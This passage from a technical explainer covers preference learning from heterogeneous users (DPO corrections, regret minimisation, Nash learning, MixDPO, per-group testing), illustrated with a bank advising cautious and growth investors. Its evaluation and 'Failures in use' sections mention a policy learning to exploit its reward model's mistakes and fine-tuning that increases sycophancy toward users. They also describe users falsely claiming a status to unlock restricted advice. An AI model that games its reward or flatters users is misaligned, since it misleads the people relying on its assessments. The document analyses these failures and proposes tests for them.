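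Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem rules out every way of combining the types' rewards for a response except a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added. Write f for the combining rule, r₁ and r₂ for the lists of rewards that the types give two responses, and c for any list of constants, one per type. The rule must compare the two responses in the same way whatever c is, which the proof expresses as

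f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁)

for some function ψ. Setting c = −r₁ shows that f equals ψ plus a constant. Substituting this back gives ψ(r + s) = ψ(r) + ψ(s) for any two lists r and s, and the only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums.

The proposition requires only that the order of the responses stay the same, which is slightly too weak for its conclusion, because the exponential of the average reward would also keep the order. But with the exponential, adding constants to the rewards would change the gaps between responses, and the best policy depends on those gaps as well as the order. Only a weighted sum keeps the policy itself the same. The result excludes max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies the types' rewards together.

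Someone still has to choose the weights in a weighted sum, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They regard the trained policy as a tool for making decisions and warn against treating it as a statement of what the population wants.

### The case for max-min and regret

Max-min becomes well defined once something outside the comparisons fixes the zero point of each type's reward. That zero point could come from the UK's targeted support rules, which compare a recommendation with no support. If the bank included "no recommendation" among the responses that clients compare, it could measure every other answer by how much each type prefers it to that baseline. Max-min would then maximise the smallest gain over no support, and adding a constant to any type's rewards would not change the result.

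A max-min policy can still be optimized mostly for people whom no answer pleases. If 1% of clients gained almost nothing from any recommendation, they would be the worst off under every policy, and a tiny improvement for them would outweigh a large one for everybody else. Min-max regret avoids this by measuring how far each type falls short of the best result it could have had. That shortfall is always small for clients who gain little from any answer.

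Regret is a difference between two rewards of the same type, so a constant added to all of that type's rewards cancels. The proposition doesn't apply to regret because regret, like the Borda count, depends on a type's reward for other responses. This also means that adding an answer can change which existing answer is chosen. Suppose we add a fourth answer, borrowing money to buy shares, which growth investors rate 15 and cautious clients rate −10. The growth investors' regret from the split rises from 2 to 8, while their regret from the share fund is 6. The fund now has the smallest worst-case regret, even though the new answer has the second-largest of the four. The fund has the highest average reward with or without the new answer.

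Regret also doesn't depend on the size of a type. That may be intended when the type is a protected minority, but it would also give a spurious type found by an algorithm as much influence as a real one.

### Correcting DPO with linked comparisons

For a developer who wants the average reward, Shirali and colleagues offer two ways to change DPO's loss. One of them needs only pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person. DPO's error depends mainly on the variance of people's reward differences. The corrected loss therefore predicts the chance of a label as

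σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V,

where h is the policy's implied reward difference, V is the estimated variance, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO, and the derivation calls for α = 1. Since σ″ is negative when h is positive, the correction lowers the predicted chance, and the policy needs a larger reward difference to match the labels.

Suppose two equally common types prefer A to B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Their reward differences are 2.197 and −0.847, which average 0.675. DPO fits the pooled rate of 60% with a difference of 0.405. In linked comparisons, 45% of people would choose A twice, compared with 36% if everyone preferred A with probability 0.6. With α = 1 and the variance estimated from that gap, the corrected loss matches the pooled rate at a difference of 0.70, much closer to the true average of 0.675.

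The correction fails when people disagree more strongly. For the bank's original clients, who split 90 to 10 in opposite directions, the true average difference is 0.44 and the pooled rate is 58%. The corrected formula gives at most about 55% for any difference that favours the deposit account. It gives 58% only when the difference is about −1.8, which has the wrong sign. The formula works only if the logistic curve is nearly a parabola over the range of people's rewards, and here the range is too wide. A developer should check that the corrected probabilities can reproduce the observed rates before using them.

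Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulated environment with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged in a circle. Three equally common types wanted responses at positions −10, 0 and 10 relative to the prompt. The average reward was higher at the two outer positions, but DPO ranked the middle one first. With α = 1, the corrected loss ranked the outer positions first, and larger values of α brought the policy closer to the best policy. The need for values above 1 suggests that the approximation captured only part of the error. Their language-model experiment did not include this correction.

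### Learning only from unanimous pairs

Their other loss removes the error completely but needs much more information. Every type must be equally common, and one person of each type must label every pair. The method ignores pairs on which they disagree. For two types with preferences of 0.9 and 0.3, the labels on a pair are as follows.

| Labels | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0.9 × 0.3 | 27% |
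| Both choose B | 0.1 × 0.7 | 7% |
| They disagree | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 66% |

Among the unanimous pairs, the odds in favour of A are 27 to 7. The logarithm of these odds is 1.35, and dividing by the number of types gives exactly the true average of 0.675. This works because the odds of independent choices multiply. In a Bradley–Terry model, each type's odds are the exponential of its reward difference, so the product is the exponential of the sum. If there are K types, the loss for a unanimous pair is

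−log σ( K · h ),

where h is the implied reward of the response they all chose minus that of the other one. This is the DPO loss with the reward difference multiplied by K.

The drawback is that the method discards 66% of pairs, and this share rises quickly with the number of types. If ten types each preferred A with probability 0.7, they would all agree on only 2.8% of pairs. At ten labels per pair, the developer would pay for about 350 labels to get one usable pair.

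This method needs even more labels when the groups are unequal in size. The bank could represent its 60 to 40 split by asking three cautious clients and two growth investors about every pair. All five would choose the deposit account 0.73% of the time and the share fund 0.08% of the time. The log of those 9 to 1 odds, divided by five, gives the correct average difference of 0.44. But only unanimous pairs are usable, and fewer than 1% would be unanimous, so collecting a thousand of them would take about 620,000 labels.

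### Why the loss cannot use the disagreements

Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss can also learn from the discarded pairs. A loss is consistent if it finds the policy with the best average reward given enough data. The February 2025 version of the paper states the theorem for Bradley–Terry preferences and more than three equally common types, each of which labels every pair. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give the responses. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, keeps the conclusion that no consistent direct loss is sample-efficient in this setting.

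The theorem as stated does not cover two types, but the reason behind it is easiest to see in that case. Let a be the odds that type 1 picks A, and b the odds that type 2 does. The average reward difference is half the logarithm of ab. If a doubles and b halves, this average stays the same, so a consistent loss must still produce the same policy. The ratio of unanimous votes for A to unanimous votes for B is ab, so it also stays the same. But the ratio between the two kinds of disagreement is a/b, which quadruples. If disagreements affected the policy, this change would generally alter it. The only way to prevent that for all values of a and b is to give disagreements no effect.

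The theorem restricts what the loss may depend on. It does not apply to a method that first estimates each type's preferences from many similar prompts, because that method uses information that the losses it covers do not.

In the Llama-3-8B experiment described earlier, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average reward by 4.3 points, or 368 test pairs, both for DPO (from 67.4% to 71.7%) and for a separate reward model (to 93.9%). These results don't reflect the method's main drawback, the loss of training data, because the annotators were simulated. The team redrew the three types' labels for each pair until they agreed, so it never had to discard a pair. With real annotators, a developer would have had far fewer comparisons to train on, and the gain might have disappeared.

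### Averaging reward models and relabelling

Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical route for developers who know the types. It has three steps:

1. Train a separate reward model on each type's comparisons.
2. Average the models' rewards for each response, weighted by the types' shares of the population.
3. Relabel the comparisons using the average reward, and run DPO on the new labels.

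Averaging the types' reward models uses every comparison, including the disagreements, and the types don't have to label the same pairs. It also lets the developer change the weights without collecting new data. In the two-type example, the reward models would learn differences of 2.197 and −0.847, and their average would be 0.675.

The new labels have to match the Bradley–Terry model's probabilities. A difference of 0.675 corresponds to a 66% chance of preferring A, so A should win in 66% of the new labels for that pair, or the loss should use 66% as the target. If A won every time, DPO would keep widening the difference, and the policy would move further from the reference policy than the average reward justifies.

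The developer has to train and store one reward model per type, and a small type may not supply enough data for a good one. An error in that model would then affect everyone's labels. In the Llama experiment, DPO's implied rewards were right much less often than a reward model's, even on labels without disagreement. The experiment didn't test relabelling, but given this gap, relabelling would probably not make DPO as accurate as the reward models that supplied the labels.

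### Minimising the worst regret

Chidambaram and colleagues aim to minimise worst-case regret, starting from the separate policies that EM-DPO trains for inferred types. They contrast this with MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that learns several reward models and uses reinforcement learning to maximise the smallest reward. Their own method needs no reward models. If π_k is the policy for type k, its log ratio to the reference policy already gives that type's reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The regret of type k under a shared policy π is therefore

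R_k(π) = E_{π_k}[ β log( π_k / π_ref ) ] − E_π[ β log( π_k / π_ref ) ].

Both averages use type k's reward, one over responses from that type's own policy and the other over responses from the shared policy, and the constants cancel. The full objective also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Optimising it directly would mean generating new responses throughout training and keeping all the type policies in memory. Chidambaram and colleagues use a lighter version, which starts from the reference policy and gives every type equal weight. Each round then has three steps:

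1. Give each person's comparisons a weight equal to the sum, over types, of the type's weight times the probability that the person belongs to it.
2. Train the shared policy on a few batches with the weighted DPO loss.
3. Calculate every type's regret, and multiply its weight by the exponential of that regret times a step size. Rescale the weights to sum to one.

This resembles group robust DPO but uses regret instead of loss, so a type gains no extra weight merely because its members choose erratically.

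The bank's clients are 60% cautious and 40% growth investors. At β = 0.1, the pooled DPO policy recommends the deposit account 96% of the time, which gives growth investors a regret of about 2.1 and cautious clients about 0.1. If only two answers are possible, a policy that gives each half the time would reduce the largest regret to 1.1. But it would also raise cautious clients' regret to 1.1 and average regret from 0.9 to 1.1. Because that policy chooses at random, two clients who ask the same question could receive opposite advice. A compromise answer that both groups find tolerable would usually be better, if the policy can write one.

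The next table shows the regrets of the four inferred types in each of the two EM-DPO tests.

| Test and inferred type | Min-max regret | Plain DPO | Equal mix of the type policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country opinions, type 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| Country opinions, type 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Country opinions, type 3 | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| Country opinions, type 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalities, type 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
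| Personalities, type 2 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |
| Personalities, type 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
| Personalities, type 4 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

On country opinions, the method cut the largest regret by 46%, from 3.18 under plain DPO to 1.73. On personalities, it cut the largest regret by 17%, from 4.14 to 3.44, and left one type slightly worse off than under DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues say their method almost halved the regrets on the personality test, but this is true of the largest regret only in comparison with the equal mix. That mix serves the types poorly because each type gets a policy meant for another type three times in four.

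A type can have zero regret without having received its ideal policy. Each type's own policy gives up some reward to stay close to the reference policy, so a shared policy that moves further from the reference can score at least as well on reward alone. More seriously, the regrets are calculated from the rewards implied by the inferred policies, not from real people's judgments. On the personality test, EM-DPO's policies ranked only about 60% of the test comparisons correctly, so a shared policy can have low measured regret and still disappoint the people those policies are supposed to represent.

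### Votes and distortion

The remaining aim avoids rewards altogether. Shirali and colleagues concede that some settings may need objectives based on choice probabilities, because people may not have a stable reward function. Nash learning from human feedback treats alignment as a game in which two policies each produce a response and a randomly drawn person picks one. The method looks for an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half of the votes against any rival.

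When one response beats every other, as the deposit account did in the table of four aims, an unpenalised Nash policy always gives that response. When majorities form a cycle, the policy has to randomise. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. Adding copies of a losing response can help another response under the Borda count, but not under this policy.

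In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility a method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method learns. The best possible distortion is 1. In the table, the deposit account averages 1.8 and the share fund 3.6, so Nash learning would fall short by a factor of 2 for that population.

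The analysis assumes that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The bounds depend on how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. Gölz and colleagues call this sharpness β, but we call it s to avoid confusion with the penalty strength.

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
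| RLHF with one reward model | At least about s | Exponential in s, or unbounded |
| DPO | At least about s | Exponential in s, or unbounded |

If s were 10, and if we ignore the smaller terms in the bounds, Nash learning would always achieve at least a fifth of the best possible average. DPO would achieve at most a tenth for some populations, and possibly far less if it had to stay close to the reference policy. For DPO and RLHF, the values in the last column depend on how the developer samples the pairs. Nash learning's guarantee holds for any sampling, and no method can guarantee lower worst-case distortion.

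Even the best guarantee gets weaker as s grows, because consistent choices reveal little about how much people care. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) describes a related fault in the standard fit, which can give weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

These bounds support Nash learning as protection against bad cases, but do not show that it will do better on a particular population. In the earlier example of a response that most people slightly favour and a minority find offensive, a DPO policy would give that response 92% of the time, while an unpenalised Nash policy would give it every time because a majority prefers it.

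Because distortion is a ratio, it also depends on where zero utility is set. Adding 9 to the cautious clients' rewards in the table would raise the two averages to 7.2 and 9.0 and reduce the factor of 2 to 1.25, without changing what people choose. A developer can therefore use the bounds to compare methods, but not to determine a client's actual loss.

### Varying the strength of preference

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, keep a single policy and let the strength of people's preferences vary. The name is easy to confuse with Mix-DPO, the mixture of several policies by Bohne and colleagues. MixDPO replaces DPO's fixed β with a random quantity, so that the loss for one comparison is

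−log E_β[ σ( β · ( log ratio of y⁺ − log ratio of y⁻ ) ) ].

A large β represents a person who distinguishes sharply between the responses, and a β near zero represents one who chooses almost at random. Training fits the distribution of β together with the policy. The method requires no information about who made each comparison and takes 2% to 10% longer than DPO.

MixDPO models β with a LogNormal or Gamma distribution, both of which allow only positive values, so it cannot represent groups that want opposite things. If the policy's implied reward favours the deposit account, every positive β gives more than a 50% chance of choosing it. The method can represent people who differ in how strongly they prefer the deposit account, but not people who prefer the share fund. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, describing the method as modelling differences in strength but not in direction.

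The method can still fit the labels of opposed groups very well, so a good fit is not evidence that it has found their disagreement. As shown earlier, the bank's pooled rates are the same as if a fifth of its clients were cautious and the rest tossed a coin. A distribution with most of its weight near zero and some at high values could approximate this and match the rates of 58%, 58% and 60% that a single reward function failed to reproduce, while describing the growth investors as indifferent.

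Allowing negative values of β would let the model represent people whose preferences are exactly reversed, but it would not help the policy serve them. There would still be only one policy, and people with a negative β would prefer the responses it has made less likely.

Imai and colleagues compared MixDPO with DPO on 425 test prompts sampled from each of three datasets. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo rated Pythia-2.8B's responses better after preference training than before.

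| Dataset | DPO | MixDPO, LogNormal | MixDPO, Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the gains on PRISM were about 3 points. On HH-RLHF, the Gamma version scored 54.9%, compared with 71.6% for DPO. The LogNormal version was never worse than DPO on this measure, so it is the safer choice. One judge's overall preference is also weak evidence of whether people who disagree were better served.

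For that, the paper reports the difference in log probability between the responses that people chose and rejected. On PRISM, MixDPO increased this margin across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. But the loss depends only on β multiplied by the policy's log ratios, so halving every β and doubling the log ratios would leave it unchanged. A MixDPO policy can therefore move further from the reference policy than a DPO policy with a fixed β of 0.1. This would widen the margins even if the MixDPO policy ranked no more of a group's comparisons correctly. The same ambiguity affects the learned variance of β, which Imai and colleagues use to measure how much the people behind a dataset differ. HH-RLHF had a lower variance than the other two datasets, but its mean was lower too, and shrinking every β reduces both.

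## Serving users and checking results group by group

A bank that has trained one policy for cautious clients and another for growth investors still has to decide which one to use for each new client. If it guesses badly, the two policies can serve clients worse than a single policy would.

### What it costs not to know the type

Suppose the bank picks a policy at random for each conversation, the cautious one 60% of the time and the growth one 40%. Like the randomly drawn beliefs in the earlier example, this matches the split among its clients but serves them poorly. Cautious clients get the growth policy 40% of the time, and growth investors get the cautious policy 60% of the time. Giving everyone the cautious policy would be right more often.

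Even a little information about each client improves on both. In the next table, a question "splits the types 90 to 10" if 90% of cautious clients and 10% of growth investors pick the safer answer. The bank then assigns each client to the type that best explains their answers.

| How the bank chooses | Cautious clients who get their own policy | Growth investors who get theirs | All clients |
|---|---|---|---|
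| At random, 60 to 40 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Cautious policy for everyone | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| One question that splits the types 70 to 30 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Three such questions | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| One question that splits the types 90 to 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Three such questions | 97% | 97% | 97% |

One good question beats three mediocre ones.

When the bank is still unsure of a client's type, the option that the most probable type prefers may not be the best answer. In the earlier table of four aims, cautious clients gave the deposit account, the share fund and an even split rewards of 3, 0 and 1, and growth investors gave them 0, 9 and 7. If the bank is 70% sure that a client is cautious, the expected rewards are 2.1, 2.7 and 2.8, so the even split is slightly ahead. This calculation needs rewards on a common scale, which comparisons alone cannot provide. Asking the client another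 question is often better.

### Four ways to place a new user

Anything that depends on a rule should be based on a verified attribute. The bank knows from its own files which regulator applies, which service the client has signed up for and whether she is a retail client, so it can select the policy before the conversation starts. It can learn much less about her tastes from those files.

The bank can learn a client's tastes through a questionnaire, which is quick and easy to audit but relies on clients understanding the terms. Or it can show a new client a few pairs of answers and ask which she prefers. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tests this second approach with human participants. Its method, UserAlign, found better responses than a competing method that used the same number of comparisons, and its lead grew as participants made more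 comparisons. UserAlign did better when participants followed an assigned persona than when they followed their own tastes, so tests with role-players probably overstate how well such methods work.

The last option is to infer preferences from conversation. *HyperTrace* (2026) builds a profile this way and checks whether it predicts the user's next choice. Its evaluation sampled only users with more than 20 turns of conversation, far more than the bank would have from a first-time visitor.

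People also find some of these methods more acceptable than others. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 participants in the PRISM dataset back two years later and asked them about six ways of personalising a model. Methods that use people's explicit judgements or stated preferences averaged 74 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that infer preferences without asking averaged 53. Participants saw the use of chat history as helpful but felt it gave them less control.

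### A test plan

Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that learned preferences have to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who gave no feedback. If a developer splits the comparisons at random, the same people and prompts usually appear in both halves, so the test mostly measures generalisation to new responses. To test on new people, the developer has to set some aside before training, use a few of their comparisons to place them, and score the model on the rest of their comparisons. The number used for placement matters, and in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested adaptation with 30, 100 and 300 pairs per new user. Even 30 is more than the typical PRISM participant supplied.

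Each group then needs three measures:

- accuracy, or how often the policy's implied rewards rank the response a person chose above the one they rejected
- win rate, or how often people in the group prefer the policy's own responses to a baseline's
- regret, where the developer has a credible estimate of the group's rewards.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to compute, but it is based on responses that somebody else wrote, and a model that ranks those well may still write poor ones. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, showed that ranking accuracy can fall sharply when a reward model is used to steer a language model. They used reward-guided decoding, which adds a multiple of the reward to the log probability of each candidate token. On a dataset of summaries, two personalised reward models ranked 77% and 78% of new users' comparisons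 correctly. On the same kind of comparisons, the combined system ranked only 50% to 55% correctly, compared with 62% to 65% for the language model alone.

The developer should report the worst group's score beside the average. A policy that always ranks the deposit account above the share fund correctly predicts 58% of the bank's comparisons, but this average combines 90% for cautious clients with 10% for growth investors. The lowest of many scores also tends to be low partly by chance. If ten groups all had a true accuracy of 70% and the developer tested 100 independent comparisons from each, the lowest score would typically be about 63%. The developer can avoid this bias by identifying the worst group with half of the test data and measuring its accuracy with the other half.

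If the aim is to reproduce the spread of opinion, the developer also needs to check calibration within each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example of two equal-sized groups in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group but still matches the overall 50–50 split. They also recommend checking for missing minority opinions. If a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of the group chose.

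Two controls show whether the groups are responsible for an improvement. The first is a single model with the same total number of parameters, training data and computing power, because three full copies of a model have three times its capacity and may do better for reasons unrelated to preferences. The second is to shuffle the group labels among people, keeping the groups the same size and each person's comparisons together, and then retrain. If the gain survives, the labels did not cause it. P-GRPO passed this check in the earlier test on film choices, because its advantage disappeared with random clusters. For a method that learns settings for each user, a version that takes less computation is to give each tester somebody else's settings.

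### Measures that flatter a method

Several common ways of measuring results can make a method look better than it is. One is to choose the best of several policies for each group using that group's test data, as Chidambaram and colleagues did for EM-DPO. Suppose four policies each have a true accuracy of 70% for a group, and the developer tests them on 256 comparisons. The best score would average about 73% if their errors were independent, and somewhat less if they tended to fail on the same pairs. The developer should choose each group's policy with separate data, or use the procedure that will assign real users.

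Reward margins can also mislead. In EM-DPO's test on country opinions, they grew while accuracy barely improved. Scoring a method's outputs with the reward model that steered them is circular, since a high score may only mean that the language model has learned to exploit that reward model's mistakes.

Simulated users are harder to judge because they are accurate for some purposes. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants and rank the same four models. Its rankings correlated almost perfectly with the human ones across all participants, but it was much less reliable for individuals. It identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when shown their real conversations and 32% when it held the conversations itself, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time, so human inconsistency explains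 only part of GPT-4o's errors.

The simulated users also had a strong bias towards whatever they saw first. When GPT-4o held the conversations, it ranked the model in first position best 45% of the time and the model in last position best 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for people. This kind of simulation may be good enough to rule out a bad model, but a developer who wants to know whether personalisation works needs individual judgements, which the simulation reproduced least well. GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly basic simulator, and newer methods may do better.

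A model that judges responses can favour text written by models from its own family. The *HyperTrace* evaluation reduces this risk by using different providers' models for personalisation and judging, and it repeats the tests with a second judge. The two judges can still be wrong about the user even when they agree.

### What tests on real people found

*PRISM-X* is the most direct test of whether people prefer a model trained on their own preferences. Participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic Llama 3.1 8B, and another was the same model after DPO on everybody's PRISM comparisons. A third used personalised DPO (P-DPO), which gives each user ten learned input vectors and trains them together with the model. Its loss is

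α · (DPO loss with the user's vectors) + (1 − α) · (DPO loss with generic vectors),

and new users get the generic vectors. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised DPO | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
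| Pooled DPO | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled DPO alone achieved about three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings over the generic model. The remaining difference of 1.5 points was statistically significant, but the difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the final rankings did not differ significantly. Comparing personalised DPO only with the generic model would have made the gain from personalisation look about four times as large.

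Part of the benefit of fine-tuning came from longer answers. An extra 100 characters in the first response raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues still found a significant advantage for the personalised model over the generic one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The prompted models did poorly mostly because they wrote the shortest responses. They were small open-weight models, and prompting may work better with larger ones.

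Kirk and colleagues suggest that most people share enough preferences to benefit from the same training, or that the pooled model had already adapted to individuals through the topics they raised. An average can also hide a larger benefit for a few people with unusual tastes. Because every participant had contributed training data, the experiment did not test how well P-DPO serves new users.

Rezk and colleagues tested personalised reward models on new users in PRISM and found no benefit from personalisation. They trained the models on 1,232 people and tested them on 139 others. A single reward model for all users ranked 77.9% of the new users' comparisons correctly, while seven personalised versions ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%. The uncertainty ranges of the single model and the best personalised one overlap, so this does not establish that the single model is better. Another single model,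 which averaged its reward over all the tokens in a response, reached only 62.1%, so the design of the reward model mattered at least as much as personalisation.

On the summaries, the best personalised model ranked 87.0% of comparisons correctly and the single model 73.7%. Each training user supplied about 2,100 comparisons, compared with 22 in PRISM. This may explain why the results differ from PRISM's, although preferences about summary style are also simpler than those in open conversation.

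Dong and colleagues propose estimating the possible benefit before training by measuring the room for personalisation, which is the gap between a single model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's own choices. For five real annotators of Reddit summaries, the majority vote already matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time. They think people are probably no more than 90% consistent, which leaves a gain of at most 3 to 9 points. For the bank's investors, the room is 32 points, since the pooled answer predicts 58% of choices and the right type predicts 90%. Dong and colleagues found the largest gaps between methods, up to 36%, for users who disagreed strongly, and the datasets with the strongest disagreement were synthetic.

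Rezk and colleagues also found that examples can work better than trained rewards. They had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared these with the researchers' own titles. With a model of 7 billion parameters, putting a user's relevant past choices in the prompt beat the best personalised reward model by about three points of word overlap. This does not contradict *PRISM-X*, whose prompts described people instead of showing examples of their choices. There, the average rating was 52 for prompts containing only demographic facts, 59 for prompts that also summarised the person's past preferences, and 65 for personalised DPO.

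### Failures in use

A model that knows a user's group may exaggerate how that group differs from others. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing it on questions where the groups gave similar answers, because the model's answers for those groups should also be similar. They also distinguish changing a model's answer from making it more faithful to the group's views. For example, adding "the client is a woman" to a prompt may change the recommendation, but that is an improvement only if the new recommendation is closer to what women in the bank's data want.

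Users can also make false claims, by mistake or to get an answer the rules don't allow. A retail client might write that she is a professional investor, or that she lives under a different regulator. If the bank identifies groups only by text in the prompt, she may be able to imitate it. The bank should select the policy outside the conversation and send any correction through its normal checks. It can test this with prompts that contradict the client's file.

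Flattery is harder to prevent because people reward it. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning raised sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale, and each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, after adjusting for length and other traits. In the human conversations, sycophancy from either side also predicted more from the other in the next turn. An investor who wants to put her savings into one company may therefore give high ratings to a model that encourages her. She is entitled to a friendly tone, but her enthusiasm should not change the model's assessment of what she can afford to lose. The bank can test this by giving the model clients with identical finances but opposite wishes and asking qualified reviewers to judge the advice.

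Personalisation can also weaken limits that should apply to everyone. Dong and colleagues found that personalised reward models scored up to 20% lower on safety and reasoning tests. Reward models judge responses, so this only suggests that policies trained with them would behave worse. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may amplify that person's extreme preferences, and proposes a shared safety model to filter the results. The bank should run the same safety tests on every policy, since an average score across policies could hide one that fails.

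Finally, rules and tastes change. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written about AI behaviour two years earlier still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it. Attitudes to investment risk may be less stable, so the bank can ask clients again after a large fall in prices and test each policy on the most recent comparisons before relying on it. It also needs to record which version of the law each label was based on, so that it can find outdated labels.

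| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Good average, one group badly served | Pooled preferences, or too little data from that group | Score each group and confirm the worst on fresh data |
| The right overall split, but dissatisfied users | Random or inaccurate assignment | Count how often each type gets its own policy |
| Large gain over a generic model | Fine-tuning of any kind, or extra capacity | Pooled DPO at equal size, and shuffled labels |
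| Good results only for people in the training data | Overfitting, or a weak default for newcomers | Held-out people with a fixed number of comparisons |
| Margins rise but accuracy does not | The policy has moved further from the reference policy | Accuracy and human win rates |
| Groups get different answers where their members agree | Stereotyping | Questions with no measured difference between groups |
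| Users like the advice but experts do not | Flattery or longer answers | Same finances, opposite wishes, answers of equal length |
| A user's claim unlocks a different answer | The model takes the group from the conversation | Prompts that contradict the client's file |
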